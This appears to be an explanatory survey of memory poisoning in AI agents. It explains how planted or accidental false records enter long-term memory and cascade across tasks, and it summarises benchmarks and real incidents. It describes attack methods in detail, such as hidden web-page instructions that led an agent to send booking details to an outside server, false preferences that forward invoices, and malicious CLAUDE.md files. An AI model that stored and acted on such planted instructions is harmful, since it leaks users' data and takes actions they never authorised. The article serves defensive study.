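# Poisoned memory and cascading failures in AI agents

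## How an agent's memory enters its planning

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment system and reading what they return. Many agents also store notes on users' preferences, facts from documents and earlier jobs, and they read some of these back when a new task begins. The notes save repetition and let an agent improve with use, but a false note can affect work long after the agent stored it. Someone may have planted it, or the agent may have recorded a mistake of its own. Either way, the error can spread beyond the task that first picks it up, because later steps, later tasks and other agents build on the results.

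### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its mailbox and accounts, and an employee asks it to send the March invoice to a client. The agent first reads what its memory holds about invoices and this client. Then it plans to find the invoice, check the amount, write the email and send it. It calls a tool to find the invoice, observes the result, and changes the plan if the invoice is missing. It keeps planning, acting and observing until it can give a final answer, and afterwards it may write something about the job to memory. A session is one such run, from request to final answer.

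*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop formally. At each step, the agent's action depends on the task, its current observation and a signal drawn from memory. In this account, reading and writing are both optional. Some agents consult memory once, at the start of a task, and others consult it at intervals or throughout.

Anything the model takes into account at a given step must be in its context window, the text it processes at once. The window holds the developer's instructions, the request, the tool results so far and the model's earlier output. Its size is limited, and each session starts with a new one. Long-term memory is stored outside the window, in a file, a database or a graph of linked facts, and remains after the session ends.

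*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is much easier to argue that an agent is safe when it has no long-term memory and resets. If the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent is behaving well, and there is no need to check what it read last month. That argument no longer holds once stored material can shape the agent's next action.

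*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) stresses that long-term memory changes an agent's behaviour through the text that the system retrieves, while the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. Developers value this because they can adapt an agent without retraining it. However, the security specialist Sotiropoulos (2026) notes in *Agentic Security* that risks that used to come with fine-tuning, inside a controlled training pipeline, move into systems already in use.

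### What the records contain

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts records, the individual items in long-term memory, by what they hold. A factual record states something about the user or the world, for example that the user prefers aisle seats. An experience record describes a past action and its outcome, for example that the airline's website rejected the company card last time and booking by phone worked. A procedural record lists steps to follow, such as checking the calendar, comparing fares and getting the manager's approval before paying for a work trip.

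Dash and colleagues consider procedural records the higher-impact target for an attacker because the agent follows them directly, whereas the other kinds inform its reasoning. This distinction is not always clear. One of their own examples, a false "preference" for skipping two-factor login, has the form of a fact about the user but removes a step from every later session.

Other authors use different names for much the same types of memory. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces the most common set of names to cognitive psychology, where semantic memory holds facts about the world, episodic memory holds dated past events, and procedural memory holds skills. Semantic memory roughly corresponds to what is called factual memory here, and episodic memory to experience. The scheme's fourth term, working memory, refers to what is currently in the context.

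### The write and the read

Two equations capture the traffic between sessions and memory. They come from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows false information through five different memory systems. The first equation is the write:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the sessions in order. $M_{t-1}$ is the content of memory before session $t$, and $M_t$ is its content afterward. Memory starts empty, so $M_0 = \emptyset$. $\tau_t$ is the full record of session $t$: the user's request, every action the agent took, every result that came back and the final response. $U$, for update, is the write step, whatever processing turns a session into records. Yang and colleagues leave the form of $U$ open because memory systems differ. One extracts short facts, another builds linked notes, and many merge new material with old.

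The second equation is the read:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the request that opens session $t$, $\rho$ is retrieval, which selects records for the new task, and $c_t$ is the retrieved text. Retrieval may be a search for the records most similar to the request or a more complicated walk through a graph. The system places $c_t$ before $x_t$ in the fresh context window, and the agent plans from both.

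The read in session $t$ draws on $M_{t-1}$, so a record that the agent writes at the end of session 5 can affect session 6 at the earliest. An auditor who reviews the agent's actions in session 5 may therefore find no harm in them. The write also takes $M_{t-1}$ as input, and its contents carry over into $M_t$ unless $U$ rewrites, merges or deletes them, so a false record stays by default. Whether it affects a given session depends on the request. A false record about billing may be retrieved when the user wants an invoice sent, but not when the user is planning a holiday.

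Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's wishes so that the agent forwards outgoing invoices to an address the attacker chose. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to all future invoices, long after the email has left the context window. In the notation, the email is part of $\tau_1$ and the false preference is part of $M_1$. If $x_2$ is a request to send an invoice, the preference can appear in $c_2$, and the agent plans an extra step that the user never wanted.

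Real agents differ from this scheme in some ways. Dash and colleagues compare two agent systems, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its stored memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, so the retrieved text is the same whatever the user asks. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a memory-search tool, and the text arrives partway through the task. Some agents write to memory during a session as well as after it. These differences affect how often a record is retrieved, but in each design a record can influence the plan only after the system copies it into the context window.

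### Poisoned and contaminated records

A poisoned record is a false or harmful record that someone deliberately placed in memory, usually indirectly. A contaminated record is a false one that got there by accident, for instance because the agent misread a document or the write step summarised it badly.

Suppose memory contains the sentence "The user wants the Leeds office copied in on every invoice." An attacker with access to a mailbox in Leeds may have arranged for the agent to store it. Or the user may have asked for this on a single invoice, and the write step turned the request into a standing rule. In both cases $c_t$ contains the same words in the same place, so the model that plans the next invoice cannot tell from the sentence alone which of these happened.

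The equation for the read has no term for where a record came from, and the rest of the system usually doesn't make up for this. Dash and colleagues report that current agents lack a robust mechanism for tracking a record's source. Text from a web page or an email counts as untrusted while the agent is reading it. Once it has been written to memory, it comes back as part of the agent's own context, and the agent treats it as established knowledge.

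This is the reason to study accidents and attacks together. The survey by Ding and colleagues does so, covering poisoned memory alongside stale memory that overrides fresh evidence and summaries that lose the exact date or identifier a later action needs. Stale records fit neither category neatly. A client's address may have been correct in March and wrong by June, and an agent that still relies on it will send the invoice to the wrong place.

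A planted record is more likely to matter than an accidental error, because an attacker can try to write one that will come up often and change something valuable, while an accidental error may concern a detail that no later task uses. The success rate of an attack in an experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary mistakes do harm, although it does show that a false record can affect what an agent does.

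### Cascades

A false record that spoils one step of one task is a fault. The fault becomes a cascade when it causes failures in other steps, tasks or agents that would otherwise have worked correctly. Ten tasks that each fail for a separate reason are therefore not a cascade.

Cascades run in three directions. The first is along the steps of a single task. If the agent takes a client's address from a false record, it may then look up the wrong tax rules, compute the wrong total and write a covering letter explaining that total. Each later step may be done correctly given its input. The same cascade can happen without long-term memory, because the original error could be a misread tool result and the context window carries it from step to step.

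The error has to pass through memory to reach a later task. The agent finishes the invoice, the write step records that it billed this client at this rate, and the agent retrieves that record as a precedent in next month's session. Memory now holds two records that agree, but the second exists only because of the first. Errors also spread between agents when one agent hands its result to another or when several read from the same store.

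The security company Adversa AI also treats propagation as the defining feature of a cascading failure, and lists hallucinations, malicious inputs, corrupted tools and poisoned memory as possible starting points. Poisoned memory doesn't always cause a cascade, since some poisoned records change only one action, and some cascades begin instead with an unintended error in the middle of a task.

### The difference from an ordinary prompt injection

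A prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though it comes from a source with no authority to instruct the model. The text may be in a web page or an email that the agent opens. An ordinary injection works only while it is in the context window, so the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent again after the session ends. According to Dash and colleagues, memory poisoning requires only one successful write to memory. In the typical case described in *MemHarmBench* (2026), the agent saves an outside instruction as a rule or preference and applies it in a later session, when the original content is no longer in the context window.

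Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, compare this to stored cross-site scripting, an attack in which malicious content saved in a website's data runs when the site later uses that data. They divide the agent version into four stages. The content enters the system (injection), survives the end of the session (persistence), enters a later context (incorporation) and changes what the agent does (activation), whereas an ordinary injection has no persistence or incorporation stage.

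In their experiment, the agent first received the adversarial content. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation, and opened a new session with a harmless request, keeping only the stored state. They tested five models on a benchmark of 486 cases from online shopping, travel and finance. On average, the content entered the stored state in 77% of cases. It came back into the later context in 86% of those cases, and changed the agent's behaviour in 65% of the cases where it came back. Overall, the attack worked about 42% of the time. Stored content often did no harm, but the attacker did not have to do anything after the first session.

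The same pattern appeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found there and named MemoryTrap. A developer copied a code repository and accepted the agent's offer to install missing software packages. Malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it could shape behaviour in other projects and even after a reboot. After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions to which the model gives particular weight. Ding and colleagues explain that filtering incoming text does not help once malicious content is in memory, because the current prompt may be entirely clean.

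### Two entries on the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the main security risks in software, counts poisoned memory and cascading failures as separate risks. It published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists Memory & Context Poisoning as ASI06 and Cascading Failures as ASI08. Some of Sotiropoulos's slides still use the release candidate's title for ASI06, "Memory & Context Injection".

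The short definitions on those slides differ slightly from the definitions above. ASI06 concerns adversaries who plant false knowledge in memory or context. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is also limited to adversaries, in this case those who manipulate a model's memory so that the change lasts into future sessions. Neither covers a record that was contaminated without an adversary. Such a record can still set off an ASI08 failure, which may start from "a single fault or malicious event". In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Downstream defence agents accept the alert and escalate it through automated procedures, and the organisation ends up shutting down its own network. According to the slide, the cause could be either a hallucination or an injected alert.

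## How false records get into memory

The write step $U$ has to condense the full record of a session, including every email, web page and file that the tools returned, into something short enough to keep. Errors can enter memory in different ways depending on the form in which an agent stores this material. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes agents that store it as a summary, extracted facts, a sequence of actions worth repeating, or word for word.

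### What the write step keeps

When a session closes or times out in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, for example, the system gives a language model the whole conversation to summarise, including what the tools returned. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reprints the default instructions for this step. They tell the model to report the user's goals and the assistant's actions and to leave out no detail. The system then inserts the summary into the agent's standing instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

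The instructions have no heading for claims from web pages or emails. To keep such a claim, the model has to put it under the user's goals or the assistant's actions, or make up a new heading. The instructions also don't require it to note where the claim came from.

Other systems extract short facts and discard the rest. *Eywa* (2026), which proposes a memory that keeps the original evidence, points out that the extracted fact may then be all that is left. If the extractor dropped a detail, no later search can recover it, and nobody can check the fact against the conversation. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared stored items with the conversation they came from and found that information had been partly or completely lost, and that rewording sometimes changed the meaning slightly.

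Users rarely see false records enter an agent's memory. In guidance published in June, Microsoft (2026) notes that memory writes usually happen separately from the conversation, which makes it harder to rely on a person to approve each one.

### How a claim loses its source

Suppose an agent looking for something else in a mailbox reads a supplier's email, which mentions that payment queries now go to a new address. In the transcript, the sentence appears in a mailbox tool result, under the supplier's name. A careful record would be "On 3 March a supplier's email gave a new address for payment queries." A shorter one would be "Payment queries go to the new address", which presents the supplier's claim as fact. If the summariser writes "The user prefers to send payment queries to the new address", the record presents the claim as the user's own wish. Similarly, the summariser can record steps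 that a document only suggests as the established procedure.

Summarising or merging records can obscure who made a statement, when they made it, or that they later corrected it. *Voice Agents* (2026) calls this provenance loss, where provenance means information about where a record came from. For example, if a user gives a delivery date and then changes it, the record may contain only the first date.

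Torres and colleagues tested an attack in which an email falsely reports that a coworker has a new address. The agent stores the address as a fact, and when the user later asks it to write to the coworker, the message goes to the attacker. Across attacks of this kind on five agent designs, the agents stored the planted content in about 98% of cases, and it took effect later in about 60%. Agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, which helps explain the high storage rate.

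An agent can also save text from an outside source as if it were the user's requirement. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), Huang, Zhang and Jia gave OpenClaw and Claude Code an ordinary question and a document that included a rule for future work, such as adding an outsider to every calendar event. OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%.

OpenClaw stored the rule 99% of the time when it arrived as plain text but 55% when it arrived as an image, and Claude Code showed a similar drop. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to treat an image's content as untrusted because reading it takes an extra tool call. If they are right, a visible sign of where text came from helps somewhat when the agent writes to memory. They ran both agents on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the rate for Claude Code may be quite different with Anthropic's own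 models.

A record that has a source may lose it later. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed system that merged similar lessons into guidelines. The merging code rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else. The lost fields included a count of the support behind each guideline and a tag, which another team was relying on, that showed how the system had generated the guideline.

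### Four channels and nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and what decides its content:

- **Explicit instruction.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what it was told.
- **Standing policy.** The developer's instructions tell the agent to save relevant information, and the agent judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The context window fills up or the session ends, and a model condenses the history into memory.
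- **Experience to procedure.** The agent finishes a task, decides that its method is reusable, and saves the steps as a skill.

Only an explicit instruction to remember something is called a direct write. In the other channels, the model infers what to keep, so a false statement can enter memory without anyone asking the agent to remember it.

They then identify nine weaknesses that let bad material through. Two are in the model, which receives instructions and data as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them, and cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from once several are mixed. Two more are in the developer's prompts, which often give vague criteria, such as saving "important" information, and typically don't tell the summariser to separate trusted from untrusted material.

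The remaining five concern how the system is built. It puts every source into one shared context, and it usually has no check between deciding to write a record and storing it. New skills also go into memory without inspection. An outsider can influence when compaction happens by supplying long documents, which fill the context window sooner. Finally, some agents revise their own skills and treat every step that ran without an error as validated.

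### Accidental records

Except for the manipulation of compaction, these weaknesses let in ordinary mistakes as easily as attacks. If a tool returns last year's tax rate, the agent may use it correctly in a calculation and then store it as the current rate. A system that doesn't check records before storing them will save this one just as it would a planted one.

A failed run can also enter memory as a success. Suppose the agent emails an invoice to a client's old address. The mail server accepts the message, so the tool reports no error, and the agent saves the whole sequence as a working method. The mistake may go unnoticed until the client complains. Dash and colleagues describe how Hermes treats error-free steps as validated when it revises a poisoned skill. The same should apply to a skill that contains an honest mistake, although they didn't test that case.

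*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* reports a related fault in its own system. When the model repeated an item while merging lessons, the software counted that item's support twice. The record then overstated how much experience supported the lesson, even if the lesson itself was sound. An automated code reviewer caught the error before a person did.

The write step sometimes adds details that were never in the session. *HaluMem* (2025) is a benchmark that tests for such inventions separately in extraction, updating and question answering. Older tests usually scored only the answer to a final question, so they couldn't show whether a system had extracted a fact wrongly, failed to update it or misread a correct record. *HaluMem* found persistent problems with accuracy, coverage and updating in several advanced memory systems.

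Summaries made during a long task are another source of error. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that an agent whose context window is filling up replaces its history with a summary and works from that. For the rest of the session, the model no longer receives anything the summary left out.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether these summaries keep side constraints, the conditions a user sets on how an agent does a job. No more than 28.6% survived in a set of naturally occurring constraints paired with records of coding agents at work. In an example about email, the summary omits the user's constraint and restates the task as deleting promotional and spam messages. An agent that follows the summary faithfully can then do something the user had ruled out.

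*Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect such errors from the summary alone. A summary that omits a constraint looks the same as a summary of a conversation that never had one.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no alternative consistently beat letting the agent summarise its own history, not even one that saved the full text to a file. Methods that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce AI research, but made no difference to other models. These findings don't rule out the loss of side constraints, because a summary can keep what an agent needs to finish a job and still omit a condition on how to do it.

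Many mid-task summaries disappear when the session ends. But when a system saves one to memory, as in the compaction channel, its omissions persist. For example, a user might tell an agent to pay all suppliers within 14 days except one whose bill is in dispute. If the saved summary leaves out the exception, the agent could pay the disputed bill months later.

### Attacks through the four channels

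Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases, to measure deliberate attacks. Each case gives an agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or running a script, and places hostile content in something the agent reads while doing it. After the session, a language model judge checks whether memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether its response reflects the stored instruction.

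The researchers ran OpenClaw and Hermes on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default settings. In the table, "stored" is the percentage of cases in which the instruction reached memory, and "acted on" is the percentage of stored instructions that later affected the agent.

| Attack class | What the agent stores | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
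| Explicit command insertion | An outside command, as if the user had given it | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Conditional command insertion | A command that takes effect once the user gives a routine reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A repeated claim that the summariser takes to be important | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact that seems worth saving | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
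| False precedent insertion | An invented account of a successful past task | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A skill with a harmful extra step | n/a | n/a | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

OpenClaw has no entry for the last attack because it doesn't turn experience into skills. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. A high storage rate doesn't necessarily mean an attack will succeed, since OpenClaw stored conditional commands more often than anything else but rarely acted on them afterwards.

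Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Hermes has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it condenses its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for a record first. The difference between the two agents is largest for false facts, which are also harder for prompt-injection filters to catch because they contain no command.

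The explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing two agents that differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributes. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile content in a block labelled as external data instead of having it fetch the content with a tool. The rates could be higher or lower in a real mailbox, or with a different model.

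### A delayed attack on six models

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested more models, including some from the largest AI companies. It studies "sleeper memory poisoning", in which an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant gets the assistant to store a false record about the user. The record has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

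The researchers made 700 pairs, each consisting of a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, and a false record. In 500 pairs, the false record concerned the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to upload files. The researchers tested one design in which the assistant saves records itself through a memory tool, and another in which a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep.

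When the assistant managed its own memory, five of the six models stored 89% to 99.8% of the records in the larger group. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stored 64%. The gap was much wider for records about actions, where Claude stored 6.5% and the others stored 67% to 97%. Most of the rates fell when a separate program managed the memory.

How much a model stored also depended on the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a setup modelled on OpenAI's own product, but less in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Claude was still fairly resistant to records about actions in more permissive setups, and Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that its safety training may be responsible.

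The researchers then placed false records among ordinary ones and started new sessions. The system retrieved the false record 90% to 98% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and 3% to 18% of the time when the request was unrelated. When the system retrieved the record for a related agentic task, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations.

That last range, the paper's headline result, counts only cases in which the assistant stored the record and the system retrieved it. The success rate of the whole attack, across all three stages, ranged from 3% to 66% on related agentic tasks, depending on the model, and was at most 5% on unrelated ones.

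The researchers also chose 25 attacks that had worked in the main experiment and tried them by hand on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false record in 24 cases, and Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 22. These results confirm that the products people use can store such records, but they can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

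### Evidence from deployed products

Unit 42 also demonstrated an attack on Bedrock Agents. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon's default instructions and left off Guardrails, Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks. A test user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. The assistant gave a normal answer, but the end-of-session summary included the instructions under an invented heading about a "validation goal". When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and quietly sent its details to an outside server.

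Amazon replied that turning on Guardrails with the prompt-attack policy is effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, which involved no real customer. Unit 42 attributes the problem to prompt injection in general and doesn't consider it a flaw in Bedrock.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that 31 real companies had tried to plant promotional records in the memory of AI assistants. Its security researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose. Many were behind website buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and traced it to freely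 available tools marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

The figure of 50 counts different prompts, so it is weak evidence of how many people clicked or how many assistants stored anything. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The report's most alarming example, a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical.

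Criminals have tampered with the files that coding assistants read for guidance. The Hacker News (2026) describes TrapDoor, a campaign that the security company Socket found in May in three public libraries of software packages. More than 34 malicious packages were designed to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. Some also added hidden instructions to files such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads when it works on a project. An assistant that followed them would run a supposed security scan that found secrets and sent them out.

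In this case the malware wrote the file itself, so the agent never had to decide that anything was worth remembering, and a better summariser would have made no difference. The attackers also proposed changes containing such files to well-known open-source AI projects, including LangChain. Socket thinks they were probably testing whether the files could get into the projects through the normal process for outside contributions.

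These cases show that people are trying to poison agents' memory outside the laboratory, but not how much harm they have done. Microsoft counted prompts and Socket counted packages, but neither count shows how many users ended up with a false record or how many agents acted on one. False records created by accident are even harder to count, because investigators have no suspicious link or package to trace.

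## How a stored record returns in later tasks

A false record in memory may come back in a later task, depending on the request, the other stored records and how the system searches them.

### Retrieval by similarity

Most memory systems look for records that resemble the request. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, set out the usual procedure for a system that keeps its memory as linked notes. When the system stores a record, a model called an encoder converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the text is about. When a request arrives, the same encoder converts that too. The system then scores each record against the request by cosine similarity:

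$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the request and $m$ is the embedding of a record, each a list of numbers. The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the two arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but with only two, a request at (3, 4) and a record at (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96.

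The system ranks the records by score and copies the best $k$ into the context, a step called top-$k$ retrieval. Xu and colleagues mostly used $k = 10$. *CALMem* (2026), which describes a memory for chat assistants, sets $k = 5$ and drops any record that scores below 0.4.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March invoice to a client, and memory holds the five records below. The scores are invented.

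| Record | True? | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| The user wants the Leeds office copied in on every invoice. | No | 0.83 |
| The user sends invoices as PDF attachments. | Yes | 0.78 |
| This client pays within 30 days. | Yes | 0.61 |
| Only head office may see billing details. | Yes | 0.48 |
| The user prefers aisle seats. | Yes | 0.12 |

With $k = 3$, the agent receives the false record first, followed by two true ones. The record about head office is the only one that suggests a problem with copying in Leeds, but it is left out because its wording is less similar to the request. With *CALMem*'s settings, the agent would receive the first four records, including the one about head office, and the model might detect the conflict.

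An attacker who can guess what users will ask can make a false record resemble those requests. The write step may weaken this resemblance by rewording the text before storing it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, compared retrieval with and without the write step for four attacks on four memory systems. Retrieval found the attacker's text 93.1% of the time when they put it straight into memory, and 77.9% of the time when it went through the write step first.

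### Why the best match may be false

Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, and a false statement can resemble a request just as closely as a true one. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have very similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. Encoders learn about words from their contexts, which makes them insensitive to a small word such as "not".

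The same thing happens when a fact changes. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared stored facts with statements that contradicted them and with statements that repeated them, often in other words. The average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for repetitions. The small gap means little, since Yadav used only 98 pairs of statements and develops a competing memory system. But similar scores would be expected, because changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters less of a sentence than rewording it does.

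*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on a larger set of real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The memory held the old and new versions, and each question asked for the current one. On 468 test facts, similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. That is close to chance, since both versions match the name in the question equally well.

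Outdated versions of a record can lead a model to answer incorrectly even when the current version is ranked first. Murshed compared two memory designs that returned the same record in first place for every question. One also returned outdated versions further down the list, while the other had removed them. Qwen2.5 answered 98% of questions correctly without the outdated versions and 33% with them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 98% and 68%. When Murshed showed the models the year of each record, the gap almost disappeared.

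Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found a similar effect with just four statements in the context. When they replaced one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the correct fact, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5, but only to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the model. Both studies used outdated facts rather than planted ones. Similarity search cannot tell the two apart, but a planted record could also carry a false date, in which case showing dates might make things worse.

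### Linked notes, graphs and core memory

Some memory systems add structure to this search. When A-MEM stores a note, it finds the most similar existing notes and has a language model decide which of them to link. The model may also rewrite the similar notes' descriptions, keywords and tags in light of the new note. Xu and colleagues intend this to keep the whole memory up to date, but a false note can also cause the model to alter true notes similar to it.

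Links can bring in a record that the search missed. Yang and colleagues found an example in Memora, a system that links short facts to the longer episodes they came from. The search missed the poisoned episode but returned a harmless fact linked to it, and the system followed the link and added the episode to the context.

Graphiti stores its memory as a graph of people, things and the relations between them. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, each fact carries the dates when it became true and stopped being true. Graphiti searches by embeddings, by keywords and by following connections. *ElephantBroker* (2026) explains in its comparison of memory systems that Graphiti also keeps the raw messages from which it extracted the facts.

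Murshed found that Graphiti's default search ignored the dates that should help it handle outdated facts. In a test on 150 facts, the system correctly marked most of the replaced facts as no longer valid, but it returned the current version first for only 35% of questions, compared with 46% for plain similarity search. When Murshed put the valid facts first, Graphiti's figure rose to 83%.

Letta, a platform for building agents, loads its core memory into every session, as Hermes does with its stored memory. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, core memory needs no retrieval. Records in Letta's larger archive and conversation history must still be found by a search.

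A language model can also choose the records. Pulipaka and colleagues used this method in their main retrieval test, where false records came back for at least 90% of related requests. Choosing with a model instead of a similarity score evidently doesn't keep out false records that are relevant to the task.

### How MemoryDojo follows a poisoned record

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo from 155 trajectories. In each, an agent completes a series of tasks. Every task starts a new session, but the agent keeps the same memory throughout. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

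Ninety-three of these trajectories stay within one domain and have 3 to 35 tasks. Another 31 mix the four domains and have 5 to 60 tasks. The last 31 repeat the mixed trajectories but first fill the memory with a long history of harmless conversations. The researchers tested A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. Mem0 extracts short facts from each session and searches those.

The attacker adds text to a single tool result, once, normally during the first task. After that, the user's requests and the tools are all genuine. The attacker's goal depends on the domain. In banking, for example, it is a $10 transfer to a particular account, and in travel it is a recommendation for a particular hotel. The attack has lasted if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later task, because by then the attacker's text can influence the agent only through memory.

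The researchers followed the poison through three stages:

- **Insertion** is the share of trajectories in which memory contains the poison after the first write. A language model judge counts exact copies, rewordings and fragments.
- **Retrieval** is the share of later tasks for which at least one retrieved item contains the poison.
- **Behavioural reach** is how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal after the session in which it read the poison.

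They calculated reach in two ways. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the goal in later task $t$ of trajectory $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ trajectories, and $L_j$ later tasks in trajectory $j$:

$$\text{trajectory-level reach} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{t} z_{j,t} \ge 1\Big]$$

$$\text{task-level reach} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{t} z_{j,t}}{\sum_{j} L_j}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a trajectory counts once no matter how many of its tasks went wrong. Suppose three trajectories have five later tasks each, and the attack succeeds in one task of one trajectory. Trajectory-level reach is then 1 in 3, or 33%, and task-level reach is 1 in 15, or about 7%.

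### Results within one domain

The table gives results for trajectories that stay in one domain, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model and poisons that the researchers had not refined. All figures are percentages. The "acted on" column is the share of retrievals that led the agent to carry out the attacker's goal.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Acted on | Task-level reach | Trajectory-level reach |
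|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the poison. The fifth, Mem0, stored it less often, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because its fact extraction sometimes leaves the instruction out. Once Mem0 had stored the poison, though, it seems to have retrieved it for most later tasks.

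Graphiti lost the poison at a different point, during retrieval. In one banking run, its stored episode contained the attacker's text word for word, but the search returned only extracted facts, which omitted it. A-MEM and Memora had the highest retrieval rates. A-MEM searches notes that keep much of the original session, and Memora can add whole episodes to its results.

Retrieving the poisoned record changed what the agent did only about a quarter of the time in four systems, and about a seventh of the time in Mem0. The immediate attack, in the session where the agent first read the poison, succeeded in 21% to 25% of runs. In those four systems, then, the poison was about as effective when retrieved from memory as when first read, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

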